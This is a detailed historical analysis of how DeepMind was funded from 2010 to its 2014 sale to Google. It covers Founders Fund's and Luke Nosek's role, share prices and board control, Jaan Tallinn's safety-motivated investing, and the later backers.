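Nosek was looking for another founder like Elon Musk. He knew Musk well, because Musk's company X.com had merged with Thiel and Nosek's company in 2000 to form what became PayPal. In 2008 Founders Fund invested $20 million in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose first three launches had all failed. The fourth reached orbit that September. By 2010 Nosek had good reason to think an able founder with an absurd-sounding technical goal could be worth backing.

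Hassabis was like Musk in his ambition and stubbornness, but was a riskier bet in other ways. Musk had already sold two companies and had put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX. Hassabis had liquidated one company and needed someone else's money from the start. Investors in SpaceX could also see whether a rocket reached orbit, whereas an investor in AGI could wait years without knowing whether the research was making progress.

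Like Thiel, the partners objected to DeepMind being based in London. Besides providing money, early investors expect to help recruit people, introduce later investors and notice trouble before it appears in the accounts, all of which is harder from 5,000 miles away. Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings. This was a generous offer for a small investment, because each meeting would require two flights of ten or eleven hours, and venture partners usually have less time to spare than money.

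Nosek took the seat. Companies House lists him, at a San Francisco address, as a director of DeepMind from 23 February 2011 until 24 January 2014, when Google's nominees took over the board. Thiel was never listed as a director, so Nosek, not Thiel, took legal responsibility for the company. The register doesn't show how many meetings Nosek attended in person. The record of his appointment predates DeepMind's fame, so it can't be a later embellishment.

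### Investing without a vote

Founders Fund was also unusual in letting one convinced partner go ahead without a vote, according to Mallaby. He is a good source on this because he had already written a book on venture capital, which he told Ferriss had led him to Hassabis.

The practice makes sense because most venture investments lose money or do little better than break even, and a few successes pay for the rest. A fund that puts $2 million into a failure loses $2 million, but if it turns down a company that would have returned a hundred times that amount, it misses $200 million. Committees are prone to the second mistake because the strangest proposals are the most likely to offend somebody.

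A made-up example shows how much the approval rule can matter. Founders Fund named four managers when it announced its third fund in 2010: Thiel, Nosek, Ken Howery and Sean Parker. Suppose each independently had a 20% chance of wanting to invest in DeepMind. If three of the four had to agree, the chance of the firm investing would be about 3%. If one was enough, it would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real partners influence each other, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would still be large for a company that most sensible people would refuse to fund.

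The third fund, which bought the DeepMind shares, had $250 million to invest. It put roughly $2 million into DeepMind, less than 1% of the total, so a failure would have embarrassed the partner who backed it but done the fund little harm. The fund was also new, with most of its money left and most of a decade to recoup its investments. Its managers had backed difficult engineering before, including SpaceX and RoboteX, which made robots for police and SWAT teams.

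Nosek still had to argue for the investment, even without a vote. In Metz's history, the founders spent weeks talking to Thiel and his partners, and Nosek would hardly have promised to fly to London if the others' objections had not mattered. He also had to work with them afterwards. The absence of a vote probably meant that he had to answer their main worry but didn't have to persuade them to believe in AGI.

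### Nosek or the introduction

If Nosek got the deal done, the meeting at Thiel's party may look less important. We can judge how much less by considering whether the deal would have happened without Nosek, and then whether it would have happened without the meeting.

Without Nosek, Thiel could have used the same freedom to invest on his own. He liked the idea and Hassabis, but he himself had doubts about London, and there is no sign that he wanted to spend his time flying there. He might have insisted that the company move to California, which Hassabis was determined not to do. Or he might have given way, or sent another partner. DeepMind's chances with the fund would have been worse without Nosek, but perhaps not hopeless.

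Without the introduction, Nosek would still have been looking for another founder like Musk, and he could have backed one without Thiel's permission. DeepMind's founders needed only one yes, and at least two people at Founders Fund might have given it. This makes it more likely that another way into the firm would have worked. But they would still have had to find one, and their only known link to Nosek was through Thiel.

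The introduction and Nosek's support may both have been necessary, so giving more credit to one doesn't mean giving less to the other. But Nosek was much harder to replace than the introduction. Very few venture capitalists in 2010 would have wanted to fund AGI research, been free to do it despite their partners' doubts, and been willing to cross the Atlantic for board meetings. An ordinary Californian firm would probably have refused, even after an equally warm introduction.

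Caution is needed partly because people at a venture firm remember their part in a famous investment more fondly than their part in a bad one. Nosek's directorship proves that he took charge of the investment, but not that the others would have turned it down.

### From August to February

DeepMind began as a shell company, registered on 23 September 2010. Its first director was a solicitor in Cambridge, and its company secretary was a firm at the same address. Lawyers often register companies under placeholder names and hand them to clients later, so Hassabis and Legg may have had no part in the registration. The change of name on 15 November is better evidence that they were ready to go ahead. On 7 December, according to Companies House, Hassabis replaced the solicitor as director and Suleyman became secretary.

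The Breakdown dates Founders Fund's investment to December 2010, which is consistent with DeepMind issuing shares on the 22nd. But Nosek joined the board on 23 February 2011, the same day as David Gammon, and DeepMind issued more shares two days later. Investors usually join the board when they pay. Founders Fund may therefore have agreed to invest in December and paid in February, in which case the December shares may have gone mainly to the founders.

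That would mean the cheque came six months after the party. This is an ordinary wait for a first investment in a foreign company, but a long one for founders with little else to live on. If Thiel's fund had dropped out in January, they would have had to start looking for investors again after half a year, with only Gammon and a few others backing them.

### The price

In this first large round, the Series A, DeepMind sold 2,996,998 preferred shares at £0.5714 each, raising about £1.71 million. It also had 3,386,754 ordinary shares, so the preferred shares made up 47% of the total of 6,383,752. At the preferred share price, the whole company was worth about £3.65 million, including the new money. The investors were therefore valuing everything else (three founders, a plan and whatever the small backers had put in) at a little over £1.9 million.

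Humayun Sheikh very likely paid the same price per share as Founders Fund, because at £0.5714 each his 43,750 shares would have cost almost exactly £25,000, a round sum. A price near £1 would imply about £45,000. His shares were about 0.7% of the company. The 1.3% figure comes from measuring his holding, as the press did, against only the 3,386,754 ordinary shares.

Ordinary shares brought in roughly £250,000. If the other small backers also paid £0.5714 a share, that money would have bought about 480,000 shares, or 7.5% of the company. The founders, and anyone they had given shares to, would have had about 46%.

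The Breakdown calls this money "extraordinarily expensive", and by normal standards it was, since founders more often sell between a fifth and a third of their company in a first large round. The British backers seem to have accepted the same valuation, which is some evidence that Founders Fund wasn't exploiting the founders, though not strong evidence, because small investors generally take whatever price the lead investor has set. A competing bid from a second fund would have been a better test of whether the price was fair, but DeepMind didn't have one.

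The founders could have kept more of the company by raising less. At the same share price, raising £600,000 would have meant issuing about 1.05 million new shares, or 24% of the company instead of 47%. The fund may not have agreed to that. To pay back a $250 million fund on its own, a company has to sell for $625 million if the fund owns 40% of it, or $1.25 billion if the fund owns 20%. A partner who was going to fly to London several times a year would also want a stake large enough to justify the trips.

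### Pounds and dollars

The published accounts give different figures for what Founders Fund paid. Press reports usually say $2.25 million. The Breakdown, following Mallaby's book, has $2.3 million for "nearly half" of DeepMind, and Mallaby has also described the deal more loosely as $2 million for half the company. A pound was worth about $1.54 when DeepMind issued shares in December 2010. At that rate, the reported sums would have bought the following:

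| Figure | In dollars | In pounds | Shares at £0.5714 | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby's round figure | $2 million | £1.30 million | 2.27 million | 36% |
| Press reports | $2.25 million | £1.46 million | 2.56 million | 40% |
| The Breakdown | $2.3 million | £1.49 million | 2.61 million | 41% |
| All the preferred shares | $2.64 million | £1.71 million | 3.00 million | 47% |

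None of the reported sums would have paid for all the preferred shares. The simplest explanation is that Founders Fund bought most of them and other investors bought the rest. The press figure of $2.25 million supports this. The pound had risen to about $1.61 by late February 2011, which makes that figure almost exactly £1.4 million. Such a round sum suggests that the fund agreed to put a fixed amount in pounds into a British company and a journalist later converted it. If so, the fund owned about 38% of DeepMind, and other investors had bought about £310,000 of preferred shares.

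Gammon may have invested in the first round, but Tallinn did not. In a comment correcting the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that he had taken no part in that round.

Another possible explanation for the $2.3 million is that Mallaby took the round's total of £1.71 million from the filings and converted it at a recent exchange rate. The pound traded at around $1.34 for much of 2025, when he was finishing his book, and £1.71 million at that rate is $2.3 million. That would explain why his version has both the lower dollar figure and "nearly half" of the company. It would not show that Founders Fund bought every preferred share, since the total would be the same whoever the buyers were.

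Both explanations could be right, because the press and Mallaby may have been counting different things. The phrase "$2 million for half the company" is harder to defend, because it implies that DeepMind was worth $4 million, while the share price implies about $5.6 million. It is adequate as a quick description of the deal, but it makes the terms sound considerably worse for the founders than they were.

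Founders Fund owned 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or about 27%, when Google bought the company, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. DeepMind sold fewer shares than that to all its Series A investors combined, so the fund must have bought more in later rounds, unless the company split its shares after the Series A.

### Who controlled the company

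In Britain, shareholders with more than half the votes can remove a director, and those with more than a quarter can block changes to the company's constitution. If each preferred share carried one vote, as is usual, Founders Fund could block such changes alone with its 38% or 47% of the company. It could not remove Hassabis alone, but the founders could not outvote all the other shareholders either. If the founders ever fell out with the fund, the result might depend on Gammon and the other small backers.

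The board was even less favourable to the founders. From 23 February to 23 December 2011, its three members were Hassabis, Nosek and Gammon. Legg and Suleyman were not directors, so the two investors could outvote Hassabis, the only founder on the board. Nothing suggests that they did. Nosek had backed Hassabis because of his ambition, and Gammon had no obvious reason to want a quick product. Still, two less sympathetic directors could have pressed Hassabis within months to make something he could sell.

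The founders briefly lost control of the board in 2011. They regained it on 23 December, when Gammon left and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined, giving the founders three of the five votes.

Another fund might have offered DeepMind the same price, or even asked for a smaller stake. But it would probably also have asked for a board seat, and an ordinary venture capitalist in that seat would have wanted to know when the company expected to have customers.

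### The first year's money

DeepMind's first accounts run to 30 September 2011. By then the company had lost £293,373 and still held £1,851,390. Together these figures exceed the roughly £1.99 million that investors had paid for shares, probably because the company had not yet paid some of its bills and taxes.

A loss of that size suggests a very small company. A business like DeepMind did not have to publish its headcount, but at £50,000 a person, £293,373 would have paid about six people for a year. Since the first shares date from late December, the company may have employed a few more people for a shorter time. Most of the researchers who made it famous joined later. David Silver, an old friend of Hassabis who had worked with him at Elixir, advised DeepMind from early on but didn't join full-time until 2013.

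These accounts show that the company used surprisingly little of Thiel's money. Its loss for the period was only slightly more than the small backers seem to have paid for their ordinary shares. If Founders Fund had not invested but the others had, DeepMind could have afforded a first year close to the one it had.

DeepMind would then have been almost out of money in autumn 2011. Instead it had enough money to continue at the same rate for about four years, or to triple its spending and last well over a year. The fund's investment mattered most for hiring, because Hassabis could show wary researchers that the company would probably still exist in two years. He could also talk to the next investors without needing their money by the end of the month.

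A mid-sized investment would have achieved some of this. With £600,000 from a lead investor and the same small backers, DeepMind would have had more than half a million pounds left in September 2011, enough for at least another year at its early rate of spending. The founders would have reached the next share issue that December without a crisis. But they would have had to hire more slowly or start raising money again almost immediately, with no Atari-playing program to show.

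## Jaan Tallinn: a later and smaller investor from the same circles

Jaan Tallinn came from the same circle as Thiel, but he bought his first DeepMind shares no earlier than the end of December 2011, after others had already funded the company for a year. Even so, people often name him alongside Thiel as one of the investors who got DeepMind started.

### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, which made him rich. About a year after Google bought DeepMind, he told a conference of AI researchers how he had become involved with the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, published the text of his talk.

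Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008 and thought it contained an important logical argument, that an AI that kept improving itself might become impossible to switch off. In March 2009 he met Yudkowsky in a café beside a Californian highway, and they talked for four hours. Tallinn left convinced that the argument deserved serious attention, although the Singularity Institute had no standing in industry or academia. He credits his years of programming, which taught him to check each step of an argument as if it were code, whoever wrote it.

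Tallinn was already seriously worried about AI by the time he dealt with DeepMind. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who later wrote in the New York Times that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills roughly one person in four or five in rich countries. Within six months of the taxi ride, Tallinn had joined the board of DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI.

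### Walking up to Hassabis

Tallinn thought he could help by lending his reputation to arguments that influential people were ignoring, and by approaching AI companies that he thought ought to hear them. His friend Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, had pointed out that Skype gave Tallinn a reason to join these conversations. Tallinn used this when he sent cold emails or walked up to people.

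In early 2011 Tallinn saw Hassabis present his research at a conference and walked up to him. Their conversation eventually led to the investment. In 2026 Tallinn said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he had known Hassabis since about 2011.

By this account, nobody introduced them. Tallinn had no obvious reason to leave out an introducer, since he credits Vassar, Price and several others with helping him in the same talk. The Institute did introduce him to other people. According to Semafor's 2023 interview *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he met Dario Amodei through the Institute. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

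Tallinn didn't name the conference. If he has the date right, it wasn't the Summit of the previous August. He may still have heard of Hassabis through the Institute. An interviewer recalled in 2018 that he had first met Tallinn about eight years earlier, at a Singularity Summit event where Tallinn gave a talk. But such a tip would have made little difference, because Hassabis had just been on stage and Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype, didn't need an introduction to talk to him.

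The Institute therefore influenced the two investments differently. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who had his own reasons to like the company. He didn't introduce Hassabis to Tallinn, but his argument was why Tallinn wanted to meet people like Hassabis. Without it, Tallinn might still have come across DeepMind, because he has invested in more than 100 start-ups, but he would have had much less reason to choose a company with no product.

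### How he became a "first investor"

In a 2025 forum comment, Tallinn denied taking part in DeepMind's Series A. He said his investment fund had invested in the Series B and C and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The mistake he was correcting is common. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, describes him as "a Series A investor and board member at DeepMind" alongside Musk and Thiel. He did lead Anthropic's Series A, which the next sentence mentions, so an editor may have applied the same label to DeepMind by mistake.

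The word "early" is another likely cause. Semafor calls Tallinn an "early financial supporter" of DeepMind, and the notes to his 2026 podcast interview credit him with "early foundational investments" in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He invested about two years before the sale, so "early" is fair, but readers can easily take it to mean "first". "Foundational" suits Anthropic much better than DeepMind, which had finished its first large round before he bought any shares.

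Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, in a copy from March 2026, also calls Tallinn an early investor, but understates his role by describing him as an adviser. He was a director, with a vote on the board and legal duties to the company. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography on a Singapore government website, correctly calls him a "former investor director" and doesn't claim that he was there at the start.

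In Fortune, Kahn (2020), *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, mistakenly wrote that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns" about superhuman AI. Tallinn had met Yudkowsky 18 months before DeepMind was registered as a company, and he approached Hassabis because he was already concerned. The same article calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reported that he offered to pay for safety research there and in the end put no money in.

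Wrongly placing Tallinn in the first round exaggerates the Institute's part, because it implies that the Institute's circle supplied two of DeepMind's first backers and makes the company look much more like that circle's creation. Wrongly saying that DeepMind was what frightened him understates the Institute's part, because it leaves out Yudkowsky's influence on his decision to invest.

### One per cent and a seat on the board

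Tallinn's 1% came to about 164,000 shares when Google bought DeepMind, worth about £4 million at the sale price. He presumably paid much less for them. The table compares his holding with those of the other people who sat on the board from December 2011. The dates come from Companies House and the other shareholdings from Pulse Nigeria.

| Director | Joined the board | Shares at the sale | Part of the company |
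|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Nosek (shares held by Founders Fund) | 23 February 2011 | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 7 December 2010 | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 23 December 2011 | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 23 December 2011 | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 23 December 2011 | about 164,000 | about 1% |

Tallinn remembers investing before he joined the board, but formally he became a director first. DeepMind issued no shares between February 2011 and 28 December 2011, five days after his appointment. Companies House also records further issues on 31 January and 24 February 2012, and he could have bought his first shares in any of the three. The discrepancy is minor, because investors often sign a contract some days before they receive their shares, and Tallinn may have counted from the day he agreed to invest. The dates suggest that he and the founders agreed on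 his investment and his board seat together.

An investor with 1% of a company doesn't normally get a board seat. Lead investors ask for one because they have a lot to lose, while small shareholders usually get only occasional reports. DeepMind's founders must have wanted Tallinn on the board for something besides his money.

They haven't explained what it was, but it isn't hard to guess. Tallinn had helped to build one of the few widely known European software companies. That would have been useful to a London start-up whose main backer had doubted that a great technology company could grow outside Silicon Valley. A well-known engineer on the board could also reassure nervous recruits and later investors. And because he took AGI seriously, he was unlikely to press the company for a product to sell.

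The founders also gave up very little control, since they could outvote Nosek and Tallinn together. A DeepMind spokesperson later told the press that the founders "always held a board majority". According to the register of directors, they had one from the day Tallinn joined until 11 June 2013, when a sixth director joined and they held exactly half the seats. They also lacked a majority for most of 2011, unless the company's rules gave Hassabis extra votes.

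The seat probably mattered more to Tallinn than the shares, because it brought him close to the work. He recalls a lunch at which Hassabis showed him, on an iPad, DeepMind's program playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks to knock them out. The program had learned to send the ball behind the wall. Tallinn admired this as a technologist, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden ability that nobody had expected.

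### Investing to be heard

Tallinn calls his approach "invest-to-be-heard". He bought shares in AI start-ups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. After DeepMind he did the same, on a smaller scale, at an American AI company called Vicarious.

Tallinn later gave a second reason, telling Semafor in 2023, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." In an interview with Manifold, recorded in about 2024, he added that he tries not to speed up the companies he invests in, and so is "always like a small investor". That describes his part in DeepMind well, but not his part in Anthropic, where he led a $124 million funding round.

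An investor's money can displace other money or add to it, depending on how much others want to invest. Suppose a company decides to sell £5 million of shares and has offers for £8 million. If an investor worried about AI safety buys £200,000 of them, somebody else buys £200,000 less. The company has the same amount to spend, and one of its shareholders now cares about safety. But if the company has offers for only £4 million, the worried investor's £200,000 is extra money, and the company uses it to hire more people to build AGI.

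By this reasoning, Tallinn should have invested in DeepMind only if it did not need his money. He may not have reasoned this way in 2011. In a talk soon after the sale, he spoke only about being heard, and he may have worked out the rest of the argument once people began asking why someone so afraid of AI kept buying shares in AI companies.

In that talk he thought the strategy was working. DeepMind had helped to organise the conference, and both DeepMind and Vicarious had signed an open letter calling for AI to be robust and beneficial. He also said that the safety concerns he and Nosek had raised had resonated with DeepMind's team. By 2023 he had changed his mind, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed another open letter asking them to pause their most advanced research for six months.

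Tallinn judged his strategy by much the same test both times, but the second test was far harder. Signing the first letter required almost nothing of a company, while keeping to the second would have set it back half a year in a race with its rivals. The first result was therefore weak evidence that he had influenced anyone. DeepMind might well have signed without him, since Legg had worried about unsafe AI before the company existed and Nosek was raising the subject too.

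His formal say at DeepMind also lasted only 25 months, until Google's nominees took over the board. In 2026 he described a slower version of the same problem at Anthropic, telling Manifold that individual stakeholders had less and less influence as the board grew. A small investment can get an investor a hearing at a start-up, because the company is small and needs supporters. By the time its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, the company may have a new owner or many other shareholders to listen to.

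### Whether his money was replaceable

DeepMind could easily have replaced Tallinn's money. Three months before he joined the board, it still had most of the money from its first round. It was raising more to grow faster, so it would have survived without his investment. Other investors were also buying shares in the Series B and C. Founders Fund alone could have bought Tallinn's shares by raising its final stake from about 27% to 28%.

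There is no sign that any later investor came in because of Tallinn. He understood software far better than most financiers, so his decision to invest may have reassured people who couldn't judge Hassabis's claims themselves. But by then DeepMind could already point to Founders Fund, which had put in far more money.

Tallinn was harder to replace as a director than as an investor. Few people in 2011 had helped build a company as successful as Skype, believed AGI was coming and were frightened of it. If he had not walked up to Hassabis that year, DeepMind would probably have raised the same sum within a few weeks of when it did, and given the fifth seat on its board to someone less worried about the technology it was building.

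## Horizons Ventures, Elon Musk and the later rounds

The rounds that Tallinn joined were far bigger than the one he missed. DeepMind had raised about £1.99 million from investors by September 2011. It raised roughly £14.8 million more in the Series B, which ran from 28 December 2011 to March 2012, and another £24.7 million in 2013. In total, it raised just over £41.4 million before Google bought it, with less than 5% of that coming by September 2011.

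The Summit led to that first 5%, which got DeepMind started. Some of the later investors came because they knew Thiel or Nosek, so the Summit also led indirectly to part of the other 95%, which paid for most of the work. How large a part depends mostly on how Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, came to invest in DeepMind, which is unclear.

### A price six times higher

DeepMind had to report its total nominal capital to Companies House after each issue of shares. After the issue of 12 March 2012 it reported £1,058.24, which at a nominal value of £0.0001 per share is 10,582,400 shares. That was about 4.2 million more than the 6,383,752 shares it had after the Series A. At the round's price of £3.5237 each, the new shares raised about £14.8 million.

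| Date of issue | New shares | Total afterwards | Money at £3.5237 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2011 | 2.68 million | 9.06 million | £9.45 million |
| 31 January 2012 | 0.23 million | 9.29 million | £0.81 million |
| 1 February 2012 | 0.02 million | 9.31 million | £0.06 million |
| 24 February 2012 | 1.13 million | 10.44 million | £3.98 million |
| 12 March 2012 | 0.14 million | 10.58 million | £0.50 million |

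The price was 6.2 times what the Series A investors had paid ten months earlier. It valued the existing shares at £22.5 million and the whole company, including the new money, at £37.3 million.

Research progress probably explains only part of the rise, since DeepMind had lost less than £300,000 by September 2011 and had few staff. Its bargaining position had improved more than its research. In 2010 the founders had little money of their own and only one large investor interested, but a year later they had £1.85 million in the bank and could turn down a low offer. The first price may also have been too low, because no other fund had bid against Founders Fund.

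Even at the new price, the round heavily diluted the existing owners. The new shares made up 40% of the company, which would have cut the founders' combined stake from about 46% to about 28%.

Founders Fund bought part of this round, but probably less than half. It held 4,490,487 of the company's 16,406,358 shares when Google bought DeepMind, and the filings show no sign of a share split after the Series A. If it spent £1.4 million in the first round, it bought about 2.04 million shares afterwards. Even if it bought all of those in the Series B, other investors would have bought more than half of the round, for at least £7.6 million.

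### Founders Fund steps back

By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to put more money into DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

DeepMind could seem "too mainstream" in 2012 because deep learning, half of its method, was becoming fashionable, even though most researchers still thought AGI was a fantasy. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began competing to hire people who could do similar work. Other investors were now more likely to bid, which helped the founders but made it harder for a contrarian to buy cheaply.

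His complaint about the price is easier to defend. Suppose a venture fund hopes to make ten times its money on a risky company. DeepMind had about 16.4 million shares by the time of the sale, so it had to sell for about £94 million to give that return to an investor who paid the Series A price, and for nearly £1 billion to give it to one who paid £6 a share. In 2012 very few European start-ups had sold for that much, and DeepMind still had no revenue.

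Founders Fund therefore declined to lead the Series C, but it seems to have bought some shares at the price the new lead set. Early investors often have the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage of the company. If the fund owned 38% after the Series A and used this right in full in the Series B, it would have had about 4.06 million shares by March 2012. It ended with about 430,000 more, which it would have bought in 2013. That is less than a tenth of the shares DeepMind issued that year, which would fit an investor that was losing enthusiasm but didn't want to walk away. The share counts would also fit if the fund had bought almost half of the Series B and nothing afterwards.

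When an existing investor won't lead a new round, it can put off outsiders. Nosek sat on the board and knew far more about DeepMind than any newcomer, who would wonder what had worried his fund. Hassabis could answer that Thiel objected to the price and the fashion for AI, not to the research, but he still had to find someone to pay the price Thiel had refused.

### The Series C

DeepMind raised the money in stages, issuing shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013, according to Companies House. Nearly half of the year's 4.92 million new shares came in the December issue, less than eight weeks before the sale to Google.

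The £24.7 million works out to about £5 for each of the 4.92 million new shares, but investors probably paid more, because some of those shares went to the founders. The three founders together held 5,039,683 shares at the sale. In 2011 the company had only 3,386,754 ordinary shares, including those of Sheikh and the other small backers, so the founders must have received at least 1.65 million of their shares later. They probably got these for little or no money. Investors sometimes agree to such grants when several rounds have left the founders with a small stake, since founders who own little have less reason to stay.

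If the founders received their extra shares after the Series B, people paying the full price could have bought at most 4.17 million of the shares issued between that round and the sale, and would have paid at least £5.92 a share. At £6.50 a share, for example, DeepMind would have been worth about £100 million after the December issue, nearly three times its value in March 2012.

Although Thiel refused to lead, DeepMind raised more in 2013 than in all its earlier rounds together, and at a much higher valuation. But the founders had to spend much of the year fundraising, and Hassabis resented the time it took from his research.

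### Horizons Ventures

Horizons Ventures invests the private fortune of Li Ka-shing, a Hong Kong businessman who grew rich from plastics, property and ports. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* names Horizons Ventures and Founders Fund as the two major venture firms that backed DeepMind. MrWeb, a news site for the market research industry, also listed both firms and Tallinn as backers when it reported the sale.

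Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists Horizons as investing alongside Founders Fund in the first round, on 1 February 2011. This is doubtful, since DeepMind issued no shares that day, and the nearest issue was on 25 February. Websites that track start-ups often put the first of the month when they don't know the day, and sometimes list all of a company's investors under the only round they have on record. Horizons could have bought some of the preferred shares that Founders Fund left over, but those cost only about £310,000 in total, hardly enough for it to become known as one of DeepMind's two major backers.

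Horizons more likely made most of its investment in the Series B or C, and it may have led one of them. Somebody other than Founders Fund bought at least £7.6 million of the Series B. Somebody else also had to set the price in 2013, and no other venture firm appears in these lists of investors.

In June 2013 DeepMind registered a new director, Bart Swanson, then an adviser to Horizons. He joined the board three days before the share issue of 14 June, and earlier investors had also joined within days of their own share issues, so his appointment suggests that Horizons was important to the Series C. It doesn't prove that Horizons set the price, because DeepMind had already issued shares in March and April, and Tallinn had got a board seat with a much smaller stake.

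How Horizons found DeepMind is harder to work out. Li had invested in Facebook in 2007, when Thiel was on its board, and Horizons and Founders Fund both invested in Spotify, so Nosek or Thiel could easily have mentioned DeepMind to people they already knew. But Horizons had also backed Skype, which connects it to Tallinn, and by 2011 it was looking for young companies in London on its own. That year it invested in a news-summarising app that a London schoolboy had built in his bedroom. A firm searching that widely in London would not have needed Nosek or Thiel to tell it about DeepMind, which was based there too.

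### Elon Musk

Elon Musk's connection to Hassabis is much clearer. By Mallaby's account, Musk got to know Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. Nosek, who knew Musk from PayPal and had been looking for another founder like him, was the natural person to introduce them. Without the investment that followed the Summit, Hassabis would not have had this connection to Musk.

Musk's trust held 505,051 shares at the sale, according to Pulse Nigeria, or about 3.1% of the company. At the Series B price they would have cost £1.78 million, about $2.8 million, but Musk probably put in $5 million in 2013. At $9.90 a share, $5 million buys 505,051 shares, to the nearest whole share, and $9.90 was worth about £6.50 in March 2013, which fits the estimate of the Series C price. The match could be a coincidence, since £3 million at £5.94 a share gives the same number, but £3 million was close to $5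 million in value anyway.

Musk's $5 million was about an eighth of the money DeepMind raised that year. It helped, but DeepMind raised about £21 million from other investors and could probably have replaced his share. His name may have helped more, as he was already famous for SpaceX and Tesla.

Musk has since said that he invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. If so, his motive was close to Tallinn's, but he came to DeepMind through a venture fund, whereas Tallinn came to it through his own worries about AI. Musk's investment is not evidence that the Singularity Institute's circle was funding DeepMind directly.

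### Banister, Hinton and the others

*Google DeepMind* also names the entrepreneur Scott Banister as an investor. He very likely heard about DeepMind through the same contacts, since Nosek was an old friend and sat on its board. The two had started a company together as students at the University of Illinois, and Banister was later one of PayPal's first backers. He could, however, have heard about DeepMind from someone else.

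Hinton held 13,126 shares, less than 0.1% of the company. DeepMind may have given them to him in return for advice, as start-ups often do with well-known scientists. Whether or not he got them that way, he did not need Thiel to introduce him to DeepMind, which was trying to hire people in his field.

The table shows the backers of the later rounds and how each probably came to DeepMind. The shareholdings are those at the sale.

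| Backer | Shares | Likely route | Evidence for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | The Summit | Strong |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | Thiel's contacts | Strong |
| Scott Banister | Unknown | Thiel's contacts | Fair: an old friend of Nosek |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 164,000 | AI-risk circles | Strong: his own account |
| Horizons Ventures | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: links to Thiel, Tallinn and London |
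| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | Independent | Fair: he worked in the same field |

The Series B and the 2013 share issues together raised about £39.5 million. Founders Fund's later purchases probably cost between £7 million and £9 million, and Musk's about £3 million. So roughly £11 million, a little over a quarter of that total, came from the two investors who can be traced to the Summit with some confidence. Tallinn's shares cost about £1 million at most.

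That leaves more than £27 million. Horizons probably paid the largest part. Banister paid some of it, and Gammon or other early backers who wanted to keep their percentage stake may have too. If Thiel or Nosek brought Horizons in, most of the money DeepMind ever raised can be traced to a party in San Francisco, but probably not if Horizons found the company by itself.

An introduction from Nosek would also be a weaker link to the Summit than Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel. By late 2011 DeepMind had a year of work behind it, a staff, and a known venture fund on its board, so many more people could have introduced it to Horizons than could have got Hassabis into Thiel's house in 2010.

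### The sale to Google

Large companies were trying to buy DeepMind before it finished raising the Series C. Timelines Wiki says that Facebook failed to acquire it in December 2012, and MrWeb, citing Forbes, says that Google tried and failed the same year. *Google DeepMind* says that Facebook ended its talks in 2013. Both companies may have made early approaches, or the first two reports may describe the same approach, with one naming the wrong company.

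Musk seems to have unintentionally helped bring about Google's successful offer. According to Mallaby, Musk boasted about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, which may have prompted Page to try to buy the company. If so, the Summit influenced who bought DeepMind as well as who first funded it, since Musk had come in through Thiel's fund. But Google was already hiring the best neural network researchers it could find, and would probably have noticed DeepMind soon anyway.

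Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, and the higher figure was close to £400 million at the exchange rate of the time. At £400 million, each share was worth about £24.40, which was 43 times the Series A price, about seven times the Series B price and, if the estimate of £6.50 is right, nearly four times the 2013 price. Thiel had been wrong to think DeepMind too expensive in late 2012, though he could not have known that a buyer would appear so soon.

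His fund still did very well. It owned 27.4% of the company, slightly less than the three founders' combined 30.7%. Pulse Nigeria estimates the fund's proceeds at $164 million, assuming a sale price of $600 million. That is about two-thirds of the $250 million Founders Fund had raised for the fund that first backed DeepMind.

DeepMind was not about to run out of cash when it sold. It had raised £24.7 million in the previous year and employed fewer than 100 people. Even if each employee cost £100,000 a year, including offices and computers, that money would have lasted about two and a half years.

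Hassabis wanted far more computing power and many more researchers, and he saw that he would have to keep asking investors for larger sums. In 2015, after the sale, DeepMind spent £44.3 million on staff and lost £54.3 million, more than its investors had paid in altogether before the sale. To grow that fast on its own, it would have needed a funding round bigger than all the earlier ones combined, and another the next year, while still having almost nothing to sell.

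Mallaby's account supports this explanation. Hassabis was not keen to join Google, but he disliked fundraising and believed Google's promise of enough computing power. Facebook offered more money, but he turned it down after concluding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both companies had wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel once had, but it stayed in London.

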